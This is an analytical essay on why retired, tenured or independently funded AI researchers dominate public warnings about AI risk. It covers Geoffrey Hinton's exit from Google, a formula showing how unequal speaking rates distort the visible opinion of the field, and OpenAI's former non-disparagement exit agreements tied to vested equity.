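# How career stage and employers affect which AI researchers speak publicly about risk

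## Who speaks publicly about AI risk, and why their position matters

Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether the systems they build could cause serious harm, including human extinction, and many have argued about it publicly. Public risk commentary means any statement about such harm made to a general audience under a name or verified affiliation, whether alarming or reassuring. Many of the best-known warnings have come from people who were retired, had tenure or got their money from outside the AI industry. However, most of the people who build the most capable models work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which can restrict what their staff say. Anyone using the public debate to judge the field's opinion therefore needs to know how researchers' jobs affect whether they speak.

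### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the method behind current AI. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, his Google post was part-time, and for a decade he had divided his time between the company and the University of Toronto. Metz (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, broke the news in the New York Times and reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. A day later, Fortune (2023) quoted him more bluntly on discussing AI safety freely: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

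Hinton's own account of why he left Google is more complicated than this evidence, which makes him look like an employee the company had silenced. On the day the Times article appeared, he objected to it on Twitter, in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced in full. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", not to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he gave several reasons for leaving, including that at 75 he had decided to retire anyway. By June 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he was giving retirement as the main reason and said that only the exact timing came from wanting to talk freely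 at a conference at MIT.

Google encouraged Geoffrey Hinton to stay and work on AI safety in whatever way he liked. In 2025 he explained that he had held back because of what he felt he owed his employer. "You kind of censor yourself," he said, and damaging the company would have felt wrong even if he could have got away with it. These are one man's recollections, and over two years their emphasis shifted from wanting to speak freely towards wanting to retire. But he consistently said that he did not feel free to speak while Google paid him, although nobody had threatened him. If loyalty alone could inhibit a famous scientist at the end of his career, it may well inhibit a younger one more, but a single case cannot establish that.

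Hinton said in the same interview that he had gone to Google because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son and could not earn that much as an academic. After ten years there, he said, his children had enough money. The company whose salary inhibited him had therefore also paid for much of his later independence. A salary can also discredit praise, as well as discourage criticism. TechPowerUp reported that Hinton told the BBC his praise of Google would be more credible if he did not work there.

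Outsiders cannot tell from a missing signature alone whether a researcher is holding back, perhaps because of their job, or disagrees with the letter. Metz noted that Hinton had signed neither of two open letters on AI from that spring. Hinton told CNN, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, that he had not signed the one calling for a six-month pause because he did not believe the United States should stop while countries such as China carried on.

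### The posts behind the best-known names

Hinton is now a University Professor Emeritus at the University of Toronto, which means he has retired but keeps the title. An emeritus professor has no promotion to wait for and no salary for an employer to stop, though friendships and a reputation remain at stake. Emeritus professors who want to reassure the public have the same freedom. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, is among the better-known sceptics of claims about extinction from AI.

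Before they retire, professors can be protected by tenure, a permanent post from which the university can remove them only for serious cause. Professors in North America usually earn it in mid-career, after some years on probation as assistant professors, during which senior colleagues judge their work. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and holder of a named chair at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned about superintelligent machines from a secure university position. So has Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was still issuing warnings in September 2026, in Digital Journal's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

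Bengio also has funding that does not come from the AI companies. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that Canada and Germany would give up to $300 million to LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Bengio founded to develop a safer kind of AI. Such funding removes dependence on AI companies but creates dependence on governments, foundations and private donors, who all have views about what they are paying for.

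An industry scientist, by contrast, is a researcher employed by a company. In the United States the employer can usually dismiss them at will, and part of their pay often comes as shares, whose value depends on how well the company does. Industry scientists can still speak publicly when their message helps their employer, or at least does it no harm. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans merely because they were smarter. Andrew Ng, another prominent sceptic, fits none of these categories neatly. He founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and the investment firm AI Fund, so he has no boss to fear but does have a commercial interest in AI.

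Founders and chief executives are in a different position because they decide what their companies allow. Their willingness to speak became clear at the end of May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's departure, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to remove this obstacle. The sentence mentions no company, policy or estimate of probability, which made it about as easy to sign as such a statement can be.

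The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Center classes 29 of the first fifty names on the list as AI scientists. Twelve of the 29 worked for companies (one was also a professor), two were emeritus professors and four were assistant professors, who in most systems do not yet have tenure. Ten of the twelve company scientists were founders or senior executives, but the order of the list favours famous names, so this does not show that ordinary staff did not sign. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also signed. In 2023 she put her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an advocacy page from If Anyone Builds It that collects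 such remarks.

The signatures show that companies do not forbid all talk of extinction. At Google, for example, the heads of the AI laboratory signed the statement in the same month that Hinton left so he could speak. But the signatures do not show how free employees would be to say that their own company's product is making the danger worse. Executives have continued to speak about the risk since then. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) described Amodei warning, just as new shareholders were buying into Anthropic, that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and reported that Hinton was pleased to hear it. More than a thousand company employees lower in the hierarchy signed their own public letter in 2026.

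### Disproportionate to what?

People often say that retired and tenured researchers are overrepresented in the public debate about AI risk. This claim compares their share of the people who speak publicly with their share of the field, so it has no clear meaning unless the field is defined.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published AI researchers to employment records at the US Census Bureau and followed 42,000 of them over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The data include people only from their first paper onward, which understates industry's share by leaving out engineers who build models but never publish. Counting every employer outside higher education as "industry", including non-profits, overstates it. The data also end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

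Counting papers gives nearly the opposite result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, attributes 68% of the world's AI papers in 2024 to universities and only 11% to industry. This is partly because researchers publish less after leaving universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved permanently to industry went on to write 65% fewer papers a year. Universities produced only one notable new model in 2025, while industry produced 87. According to the AI Index's education chapter, most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to companies, but industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, excluding the self-employed and the unemployed.

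| What one counts | Industry | Universities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing AI researchers, US, 2019 | 68% | 32% | Akcigit and colleagues |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024, all outcomes | 63% | 32% | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers, worldwide, 2024 | 11% | 68% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, worldwide, 2025 | 92% | 1% | Stanford HAI |

The choice of unit determines whether company scientists appear over-represented among the signatories. Of the 29 AI scientists near the top of the extinction statement, 41% worked for companies. Company scientists were heavily over-represented relative to their share of papers, but under-represented relative to their share of researchers. They remain under-represented if everyone outside a university is counted as industry, as Akcigit and colleagues do, which raises the 41% to about half. People are the right unit for judging what researchers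 believe. But even the 68% figure is too broad for judging what the builders of frontier systems believe, because it includes every company that employs a published AI researcher, and most of those companies don't train frontier systems.

Career stage is harder to measure, because none of these counts separates tenured or emeritus professors from students and junior staff. The share with tenure is at most the 32% who work in universities, and probably far lower. Age is a rough guide to career stage. Akcigit and colleagues put the median age of AI researchers at 37 in industry and 42 in universities, so Hinton, at 75, was far from typical. A 37-year-old in industry has perhaps three decades of career left to protect, and more money at stake than a professor. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities.

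### Holding a view, stating it and being heard

Arguments about which researchers speak publicly about AI risk tend to conflate who holds a view, who states it and who is heard. Hinton's case helps to separate these, because they came at different times. He told Nicholas Thompson in the Digital Watch interview that he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. In March, while he was still on Google's payroll, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he replied. "That's all I'll say." In May he was telling anyone who asked. By his own dating, he already had the fear in March, and it was mainly his readiness to state it that changed in the spring.

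Fame also affects which researchers the public hears. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and in an interview with the Nobel Prize website just after he learned of the award, he said he hoped it would make people take his fears about AI more seriously. The prize greatly enlarged his audience, though it added no evidence for those fears. In November 2026 he was still attracting press coverage, at lectures named after him where he shared the stage with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported both men's warnings. Fame of this kind comes late in a career, if at all, so the researchers the public hears would be older than researchers in general even if all of them spoke equally often.

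Steven Bartlett, the podcaster who interviewed Hinton in 2025, said that people still in the industry were often hesitant to speak openly with him, though they would do so in private. Hinton answered that he had an advantage over them because he was older and unemployed. The exchange is suggestive, but Bartlett chooses whom to invite, and he did not say what the reluctant guests had told him. Their absence does not show whether company scientists are calm or frightened. To infer either, we would need to know how many people on each side choose to speak, and how many of those the press passes over.

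Public debate may understate how worried AI researchers are, because contracts, pay and loyalty keep worried company researchers quiet. It may instead overstate their worry, because researchers who see no emergency have little reason to speak, while alarm attracts attention and money. Or the two effects may roughly cancel, so that the public sees about the right balance of opinion, although the people who voice it are not typical of the field.

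## How unequal willingness to speak distorts the visible balance of opinion

Whether public statements overstate or understate researchers' concern about AI risk depends on how readily worried researchers speak compared with unworried ones. The prominence of emeritus and tenured professors among the people who warn about AI does not by itself show which group speaks more readily.

### The formula

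Suppose a field contains W researchers who are worried about serious harm from AI and U who are not. The dividing line can be anything, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, as long as it is the same for people who speak and people who stay silent. The true odds of worry are W divided by U. If 600 researchers are worried and 200 are not, the odds are 3 to 1, meaning 75% are worried.

Let w be the speaking rate of the worried, meaning the share of them who state their view publicly, and let u be the speaking rate of the unworried. The public then hears W × w worried people and U × u unworried people. The visible odds are one number divided by the other:

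visible odds = (W × w) ÷ (U × u)

= (W ÷ U) × (w ÷ u) = true odds × (speaking rate of the worried ÷ speaking rate of the unworried)

The distortion depends on the ratio between the rates at which worried and unworried researchers speak publicly, not on how high those rates are. If 1% of each group speaks, the visible balance matches the true one, apart from chance variation in small numbers, even though almost everyone is silent. If 1% of the worried and 0.5% of the unworried speak, the ratio of worried to unworried researchers among those who speak is double the true ratio.

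A listener who knows how likely worried researchers are to speak, relative to unworried ones, can estimate the field's opinion from the voices heard in public. Suppose the public hears three worried researchers for every unworried one. If the worried are three times as likely to speak, the field is evenly split. If they are nine times as likely, only 25% of the field is worried, and if they are a third as likely, 90% is. A listener who does not know this ratio can therefore conclude very little from the number of voices on each side.

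### An invented field of 1,000 researchers

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 700 work in industry and 300 in universities, and half of each group is worried about AI risk. Unworried researchers speak publicly more readily than worried ones in industry, while the reverse is true in universities.

| Group | Researchers | Speaking rate | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, worried | 350 | 1% | 3.5 |
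| Industry, unworried | 350 | 2% | 7 |
| Universities, worried | 150 | 6% | 9 |
| Universities, unworried | 150 | 3% | 4.5 |

(The fractional counts are averages.) Universities employ 30% of the researchers but supply 9 of the 12.5 worried speakers, or 72%, so the people issuing warnings are a badly skewed sample of the field. Yet 12.5 of the 24 speakers are worried, or 52%, which is very close to the true 50%, because industry's surplus of reassuring speakers nearly cancels the universities' surplus of worried ones. The overall balance among speakers depends on the ratio between the speaking rates across the whole field, which are 2.5% for the worried and 2.3% for the unworried.

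The worried share of all speakers depends partly on how often unworried academics speak. If their speaking rate rises from 3% to 6%, the number of unworried speakers rises from 11.5 to 16 and the worried share falls to 44%. If the rate instead drops to 1%, there are 8.5 unworried speakers and the worried share rises to 60%. Universities supply 72% of the worried speakers in every case, because only the speaking rate of unworried academics changes. The origin of the worried speakers therefore doesn't show whether the public picture is biased, or in which direction. Finding that out also requires counting the unworried people, who attract much less curiosity, including those who don't speak.

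When companies restrict what their staff say, the effect on the visible balance of opinion depends on whom the restriction silences in practice, whatever its wording. Evidence that companies silence their staff therefore does not establish the direction of the distortion either. Suppose every company in the example banned all talk of risk, reassuring or alarming. Only the academics would still speak, 9 worried and 4.5 unworried, and the field would look 67% worried. This would exaggerate the alarm, because the company scientists who used to speak were mostly calm. If the companies silenced only their worried staff, the visible share of worried researchers would instead fall to 44%.

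### Softened statements

The formula treats everyone as either silent or candid, but many people are neither. Hinton, for example, gave CBS News a guarded answer in March 2023, two months before he gave his full warning.

Worried researchers who soften their views can distort the visible balance more than those who stay silent. In the example, 12.5 of the 24 speakers are worried, or 52%. If 2.5 of them stop speaking, 10 of the remaining 21.5 speakers are worried, or 47%. If those 2.5 instead speak so mildly that listeners take them for unworried, only 10 of the 24 speakers appear worried, or 42%. The drop is about twice as large because softening moves speakers from the worried count to the unworried count, while silence only removes them from the worried count.

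Most researchers who soften their views in public probably still come across as worried. For example, a researcher who privately thinks catastrophe is more likely than not may call it "a serious concern". Listeners will correctly count that person among the worried, but they won't know how worried the person is. This matters because researchers who agree that there is some danger can still disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 50%, and those figures would justify very different policies.

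The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop its development, thinks it is a serious problem when people soften their stated views. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people to say what they actually believe "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. It argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a person who voices a fear as though it were shameful teaches them to treat it as shameful. The argument rests on the experience, rather than any measurement, of an advocate with an extreme view, who might easily mistake an honestly moderate statement for a timid one. Other listeners also cannot tell a moderate opinion from a softened one without some private or anonymous record to compare it with.

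### Choosing a job and being changed by it

The example assumed that worry is equally common in companies and universities, but researchers' views may affect where they choose to work. Suppose worried people tend to avoid companies, so that 280 of the 700 industry scientists and 220 of the 300 academics are worried. The field is still evenly split, and all four speaking rates are unchanged. Yet the worried share of speakers rises from 52% to 60%, because more of the worried researchers now work in universities, where they speak more freely.

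Sorting can also work in the opposite direction, because some researchers join frontier companies out of worry and want to make the systems safer. If 420 of the industry scientists and only 80 of the academics are worried, the visible share falls to 42%, even though individual views and employers' rules are the same in both versions.

Public statements by company scientists and professors are hard to compare because researchers' views on risk may affect where they choose to work. If company scientists sound calmer than professors, their employers may be restraining them, in which case they are more worried than they sound. Alternatively, the most alarmed candidates may never have applied, and the scientists who did may be as calm as they sound.

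Pay might also change what people believe. A researcher might join a company unsure about the danger, earn shares in it for five years, and sincerely come to think the danger is remote. This person would give the same answer in an anonymous survey as to a newspaper. In the formula, the researcher has moved from W to U, so the true odds have changed and the visible odds have changed with them. Public debate would then represent the field's opinion accurately, but that opinion would be worse evidence about AI. The opposite could happen to a researcher whose grants, friends and reputation all depend on the danger being real.

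Following people as they change jobs would help only somewhat. Someone who joins a frontier company gets a salary and sees unreleased models, and either could explain a later change of mind.

### What listeners can infer from silence

Most researchers make no public statement about the risk, so it would be useful to know what their silence means. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a simpler case, in which a seller of boxed apples may withhold information but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.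 Buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, so the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything that matters. In a version where the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he heard.

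If everyone knows that a frontier AI company likes reassurance, a scientist there who is calm about AI risk has something to gain by saying so. This reasoning would seem to imply that a silent scientist is worried, and that the public should count every quiet employee as alarmed.

That inference is far too strong. Grossman restricted his result to claims that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot easily verify. A scientist's statement that the chance of catastrophe is 1% resembles the boast because nobody can check whether the speaker believes it. An employee who fears catastrophe can say it as easily as one who doesn't. In the original papers' models, disclosure also has no drawbacks for the speaker, whereas a company scientist may need permission to speak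 and may be penalized for speaking without it.

Milgrom himself pointed out the most damaging assumption, which is that the buyer can detect concealment, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". The public cannot do this with AI researchers. An engineer who is afraid to speak looks the same as one who is too busy or has never formed a view about extinction. The disclosure models fit companies better than individuals. If everyone knows that a company has run a safety test, and outsiders could check the result, failure to publish it is a reason for suspicion.

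Silence may also hide strong views of both kinds. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the business-school professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng described a speaker who dislikes risk and does not know what the audience wants to hear. Their result requires both conditions. Any audience will tolerate a moderate disclosure, while an extreme one will please some listeners and upset others. People with extreme information at either end therefore stay silent, and those with moderate information speak. Listeners can infer that a silent person has extreme information, but not in which direction.

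A young researcher who might next apply to a frontier company or to a safety charity is in roughly this position. If many researchers are, the public hears a narrower range of opinion than exists, even if the balance between the sides is about right. The model fits an established company scientist less well, because he usually has a good idea of what his employer would like. The loudest voices in the AI debate include some of the most extreme. This is not quite a counterexample, because in the model more risk-averse speakers are more likely to stay silent, and a professor with tenure has less to fear.

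Real audiences seem to be more trusting than these theories assume. The economists Jin and Luca, with a co-author, had people play a simple disclosure game in pairs. Senders revealed good information and withheld worse information, and receivers were not suspicious enough about what was missing, so senders profited from withholding. That game is very different from reading a newspaper and wondering what Google's engineers think. Still, if readers make the same mistake, they will tend to assume that worried employees who stay silent aren't worried.

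### Stating a view one does not hold

Instead of staying silent, some people express an opinion they privately reject. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification. His later book defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates the following spring that the Shah would probably survive. On Kuran's account, many Iranians wanted change but hid it while the opposition looked weak, and their silence kept it looking that way.

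In the model, each person has a private preference x between 0, for the government, and 1, for the opposition, and must publicly back one of them. Backing a side brings a reputational reward that grows with the side's expected share of support. It also brings a satisfaction from integrity, which is greater the closer the side is to x. If S is the opposition's expected share, a person backs the opposition when

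F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and N is the value of integrity. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. Everyone therefore has a tipping point, and it comes sooner for those who privately dislike the government more.

Small differences in how many colleagues each scientist waits for before speaking out can have a large effect on how many speak. In a laboratory of ten worried scientists, one might speak out alone, another once one colleague had, a third once two had, and so on up to the tenth. All ten would end up speaking. If the second scientist were slightly more cautious and waited for two colleagues instead of one, only the first would speak, and the laboratory would appear to contain only one worried scientist, even though all ten held the same private opinions as before.

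The speaking rates w and u in the formula therefore depend on who has already spoken, rather than being fixed traits of the two camps, and they can change suddenly. A sudden wave of public worry, such as the employee letter of 2026, may mean that people have changed their minds or only that they have stopped hiding their views. Hindsight is a poor guide to which happened because, as Kuran noted, once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can construct a story in which it was inevitable.

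Several of his assumptions fit AI researchers poorly. Everyone in his model ends up backing either the government or the opposition, but an AI researcher can nearly always say nothing. Researchers probably find that easier than lying, so falsification may be rare even where silence is common. He also treats each person's influence on the outcome as negligible, which is reasonable for an Iranian shopkeeper but much less so for a Turing Award winner. Finally, he assumes that a salary can change what people say but not what they believe, so his model cannot represent a researcher who sincerely worries less about risk because he owns shares in an AI company.

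Which views go unspoken may also depend on the employer. Researchers at a company that sells AI may well feel pressure to be reassuring, while someone in a research group that exists to prevent catastrophe may keep quiet after coming to think the danger is exaggerated.

### Leaving and speaking up

An unhappy employee can also quit. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to fix the problems). Loyalty can make a person choose voice over exit. He warned that exit and voice can work against each other, because voice is "fatally weakened" when the members who care most about quality leave.

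Hirschman's scheme assumes that a person who exits escapes the problem, though in the same book he distinguished private goods, which one can leave, from public goods, which one cannot. A customer who stops buying a bad coffee no longer drinks it, but a scientist who leaves an AI company because its products might kill everyone is in as much danger as before. Leaving also made it possible for Hinton and others to speak, so in this field it is not an alternative to speaking. And voice, in Hirschman's sense, is mainly directed at the organisation to make it improve, so a worried employee may speak out in internal meetings for years without the public knowing.

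In an essay first published in 1974 that shares the title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) revised his view of how hard it is to leave (exit) or speak out (voice). He had assumed that only loyalty made leaving hard, but now accepted that it can also be expensive. An AI scientist with unvested shares, for example, can lose a lot of money by leaving. Hirschman had also treated speaking out as a burden. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes find it fulfilling in itself, especially when the public interest is at stake. He expected customers to leave quietly if a food tasted worse, but to complain if it was a health hazard.

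This gives worried researchers a reason to speak that unworried researchers mostly lack. People who believe a technology threatens humanity may find it rewarding to campaign about it, even if doing so somewhat harms their careers. If Hirschman is right, w could exceed u even where only the worried are penalized for speaking.

But Hirschman also explained why people who care a great deal may do nothing. A safer policy benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. He wrote that apparent apathy is often considerable interest combined with the hope that someone else will act. A company scientist who sees Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in the news every month may reasonably feel that others are already giving the warning. Kuran's model predicts the opposite, that every new speaker makes the next more likely. Both effects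 may be real, since famous researchers could well discourage colleagues who think their own contribution unnecessary while encouraging those who were only afraid of being alone.

Departures from industry change the visible balance of opinion even when nobody changes their mind. If 50 of the worried industry scientists in the invented field left for universities and began to speak as readily as other worried academics, the worried share of scientists speaking publicly would rise from 52% to 57%, while the worried share of those still in industry would fall from 50% to 46%.

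## Exit agreements, equity and whistleblower law

Researchers who resign can criticise their former employer only if their exit agreement allows it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not tell anyone about it.

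### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI had leverage over departing staff because they had often received most of their pay as equity, which vests in stages, usually over several years. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, and people in Silicon Valley tend to think of it as theirs. But the founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's staff equity said that departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is normally only a promise not to sue over past disputes, so even employees who had read the documents had little reason to expect anything more restrictive.

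The release that leavers received was much broader. According to the news site Vox, which uncovered the agreement and is quoted in Christian's *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, it banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses, which required leavers to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and avoid derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer, so a critical blog post could in principle have financially ruined its author.

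Departing employees also had little time to seek advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he would be unable to sell his units. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell equity only at occasional sales it arranged, and anyone it excluded would have held equity they could not turn into cash. Departing employees who signed made a lifelong promise in return for keeping what they had already earned.

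### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and would not sign the exit agreement. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because he had not signed, he was free to confirm publicly that he had refused.

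Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. A day later its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision that allowed the company to cancel equity and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. Altman had signed the founding papers that let the company take equity back. His signature doesn't prove he had read the provision, but it makes his claim that he didn't know about it harder to accept.

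Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former staff from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

The threat of losing equity could silence former OpenAI employees even if the company never carried it out. OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's equity, and that may well be true. Kokotajlo believed he had given his up, but the company reversed course before it became clear whether he would actually lose it. The threat was also hard to withdraw completely. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, signed the agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview.

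In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible securities violations to it, whatever their contracts say. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports. The rule covers only what employees tell the SEC, so it gives them no right to talk to a newspaper.

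### What the clause suppressed

OpenAI's clause barred former employees from disparaging the company but let them praise it, so it discouraged only those who were worried from speaking. Those who signed could still say that AI might kill everyone, as long as they did not suggest that OpenAI was making this more likely. The clause therefore probably distorted public perception of OpenAI's conduct more than public perception of how worried AI researchers were in general.

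It is also unclear how many people kept quiet because of the non-disparagement clause. Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI testing group METR, signed an agreement containing one when she left OpenAI. Replying to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She said the agreement had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted to be known for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

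Barnes thought other pressures mattered more. One was the non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information and so rules out any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company. A non-disparagement clause therefore adds a restriction only on criticism based on public facts. She also mentioned companies' informal power to make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Kokotajlo and Saunders likewise told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak, even without a ban on criticism. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 did not remove those agreements.

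Confidentiality also has a legitimate purpose. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued that safety work there depended on people trusting their colleagues to keep confidences. If he is right, employees could become less candid with each other if any of them might talk to the press. This is a stronger argument for keeping technical details and private conversations secret than for banning criticism based on public facts.

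### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user, citing private information, alleged that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had started removing them that June. He also said that past signers were free to disclose them and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

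He confirmed in his reply that the clauses existed, but did not say how many people signed them. Some current employees said they were under no such agreement. This is weak evidence about what departing employees are asked to sign, because OpenAI's staff saw the full terms only when they left. At least one former Anthropic employee said the company had never offered such an agreement.

Severance pay is usually money that a leaver would not otherwise get, so someone who turns it down is no worse off than before. OpenAI's leavers, by contrast, stood to lose something they already had. A company might also have a fair reason to pay for silence, for example if it has dismissed someone for good cause and fears a misleading campaign, but a narrow promise not to complain about the dismissal would be enough for that. A secret promise misleads the public equally, however the company obtained it, because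 listeners will take the signer's silence for contentment.

Much less is public about Google's agreements. In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, current and former staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI complained about broad confidentiality agreements. One person who had left OpenAI mentioned a temporary restriction on recruiting in an agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and called it far more normal than OpenAI's terms. This doesn't suggest a lifelong ban on criticism, but one person's description can't rule out such a ban for others.

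### Asking former staff whether they are free to speak

To get round the secrecy, the LessWrong post invited former OpenAI staff to say publicly if they were free to criticise the company, so that readers could infer more from the silence of the rest. The idea came from the "warrant canary". American telephone and internet companies sometimes receive secret government orders for customer data and may not reveal them, so some posted a notice saying that they had never received one, which they could quietly take down if an order arrived.

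*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported their release from it. It raised particular concern about former staff who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments, because the public relies on them to judge companies such as OpenAI. One commenter objected that people in those jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. That may be true, but an official who does feel compelled to speak should not have a hidden reason to hold back.

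The proposal works only if most of the former employees who are free to speak say so. Suppose OpenAI has released 250 of 500 former employees and five of them announce it. Of the 495 who stay silent, 250 (51%) are still bound, so a person's silence is almost no evidence that they are bound. If 225 of the released employees announce it, only 275 people are silent, and 91% of them are bound.

Many former employees who were free of the non-disparagement clause had reasons not to say so publicly when asked. One noticed that his release email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. Announcing his release would have revealed the agreement, so he kept quiet until he had asked the company for permission. Others may never have seen the request. A former employee who declares herself free of the clause may still be bound by a non-disclosure agreement, so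 her silence does not show that she has no criticisms.

### Equity without a clause

Equity can discourage criticism even if no contract mentions it. Suppose a company grants a scientist $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. After one year, she would lose $3 million in unvested shares if she resigned to speak publicly, or if she spoke while employed and the company dismissed her. The unvested shares give her a reason to stay and avoid annoying anyone, even if the company never intended them to keep her quiet.

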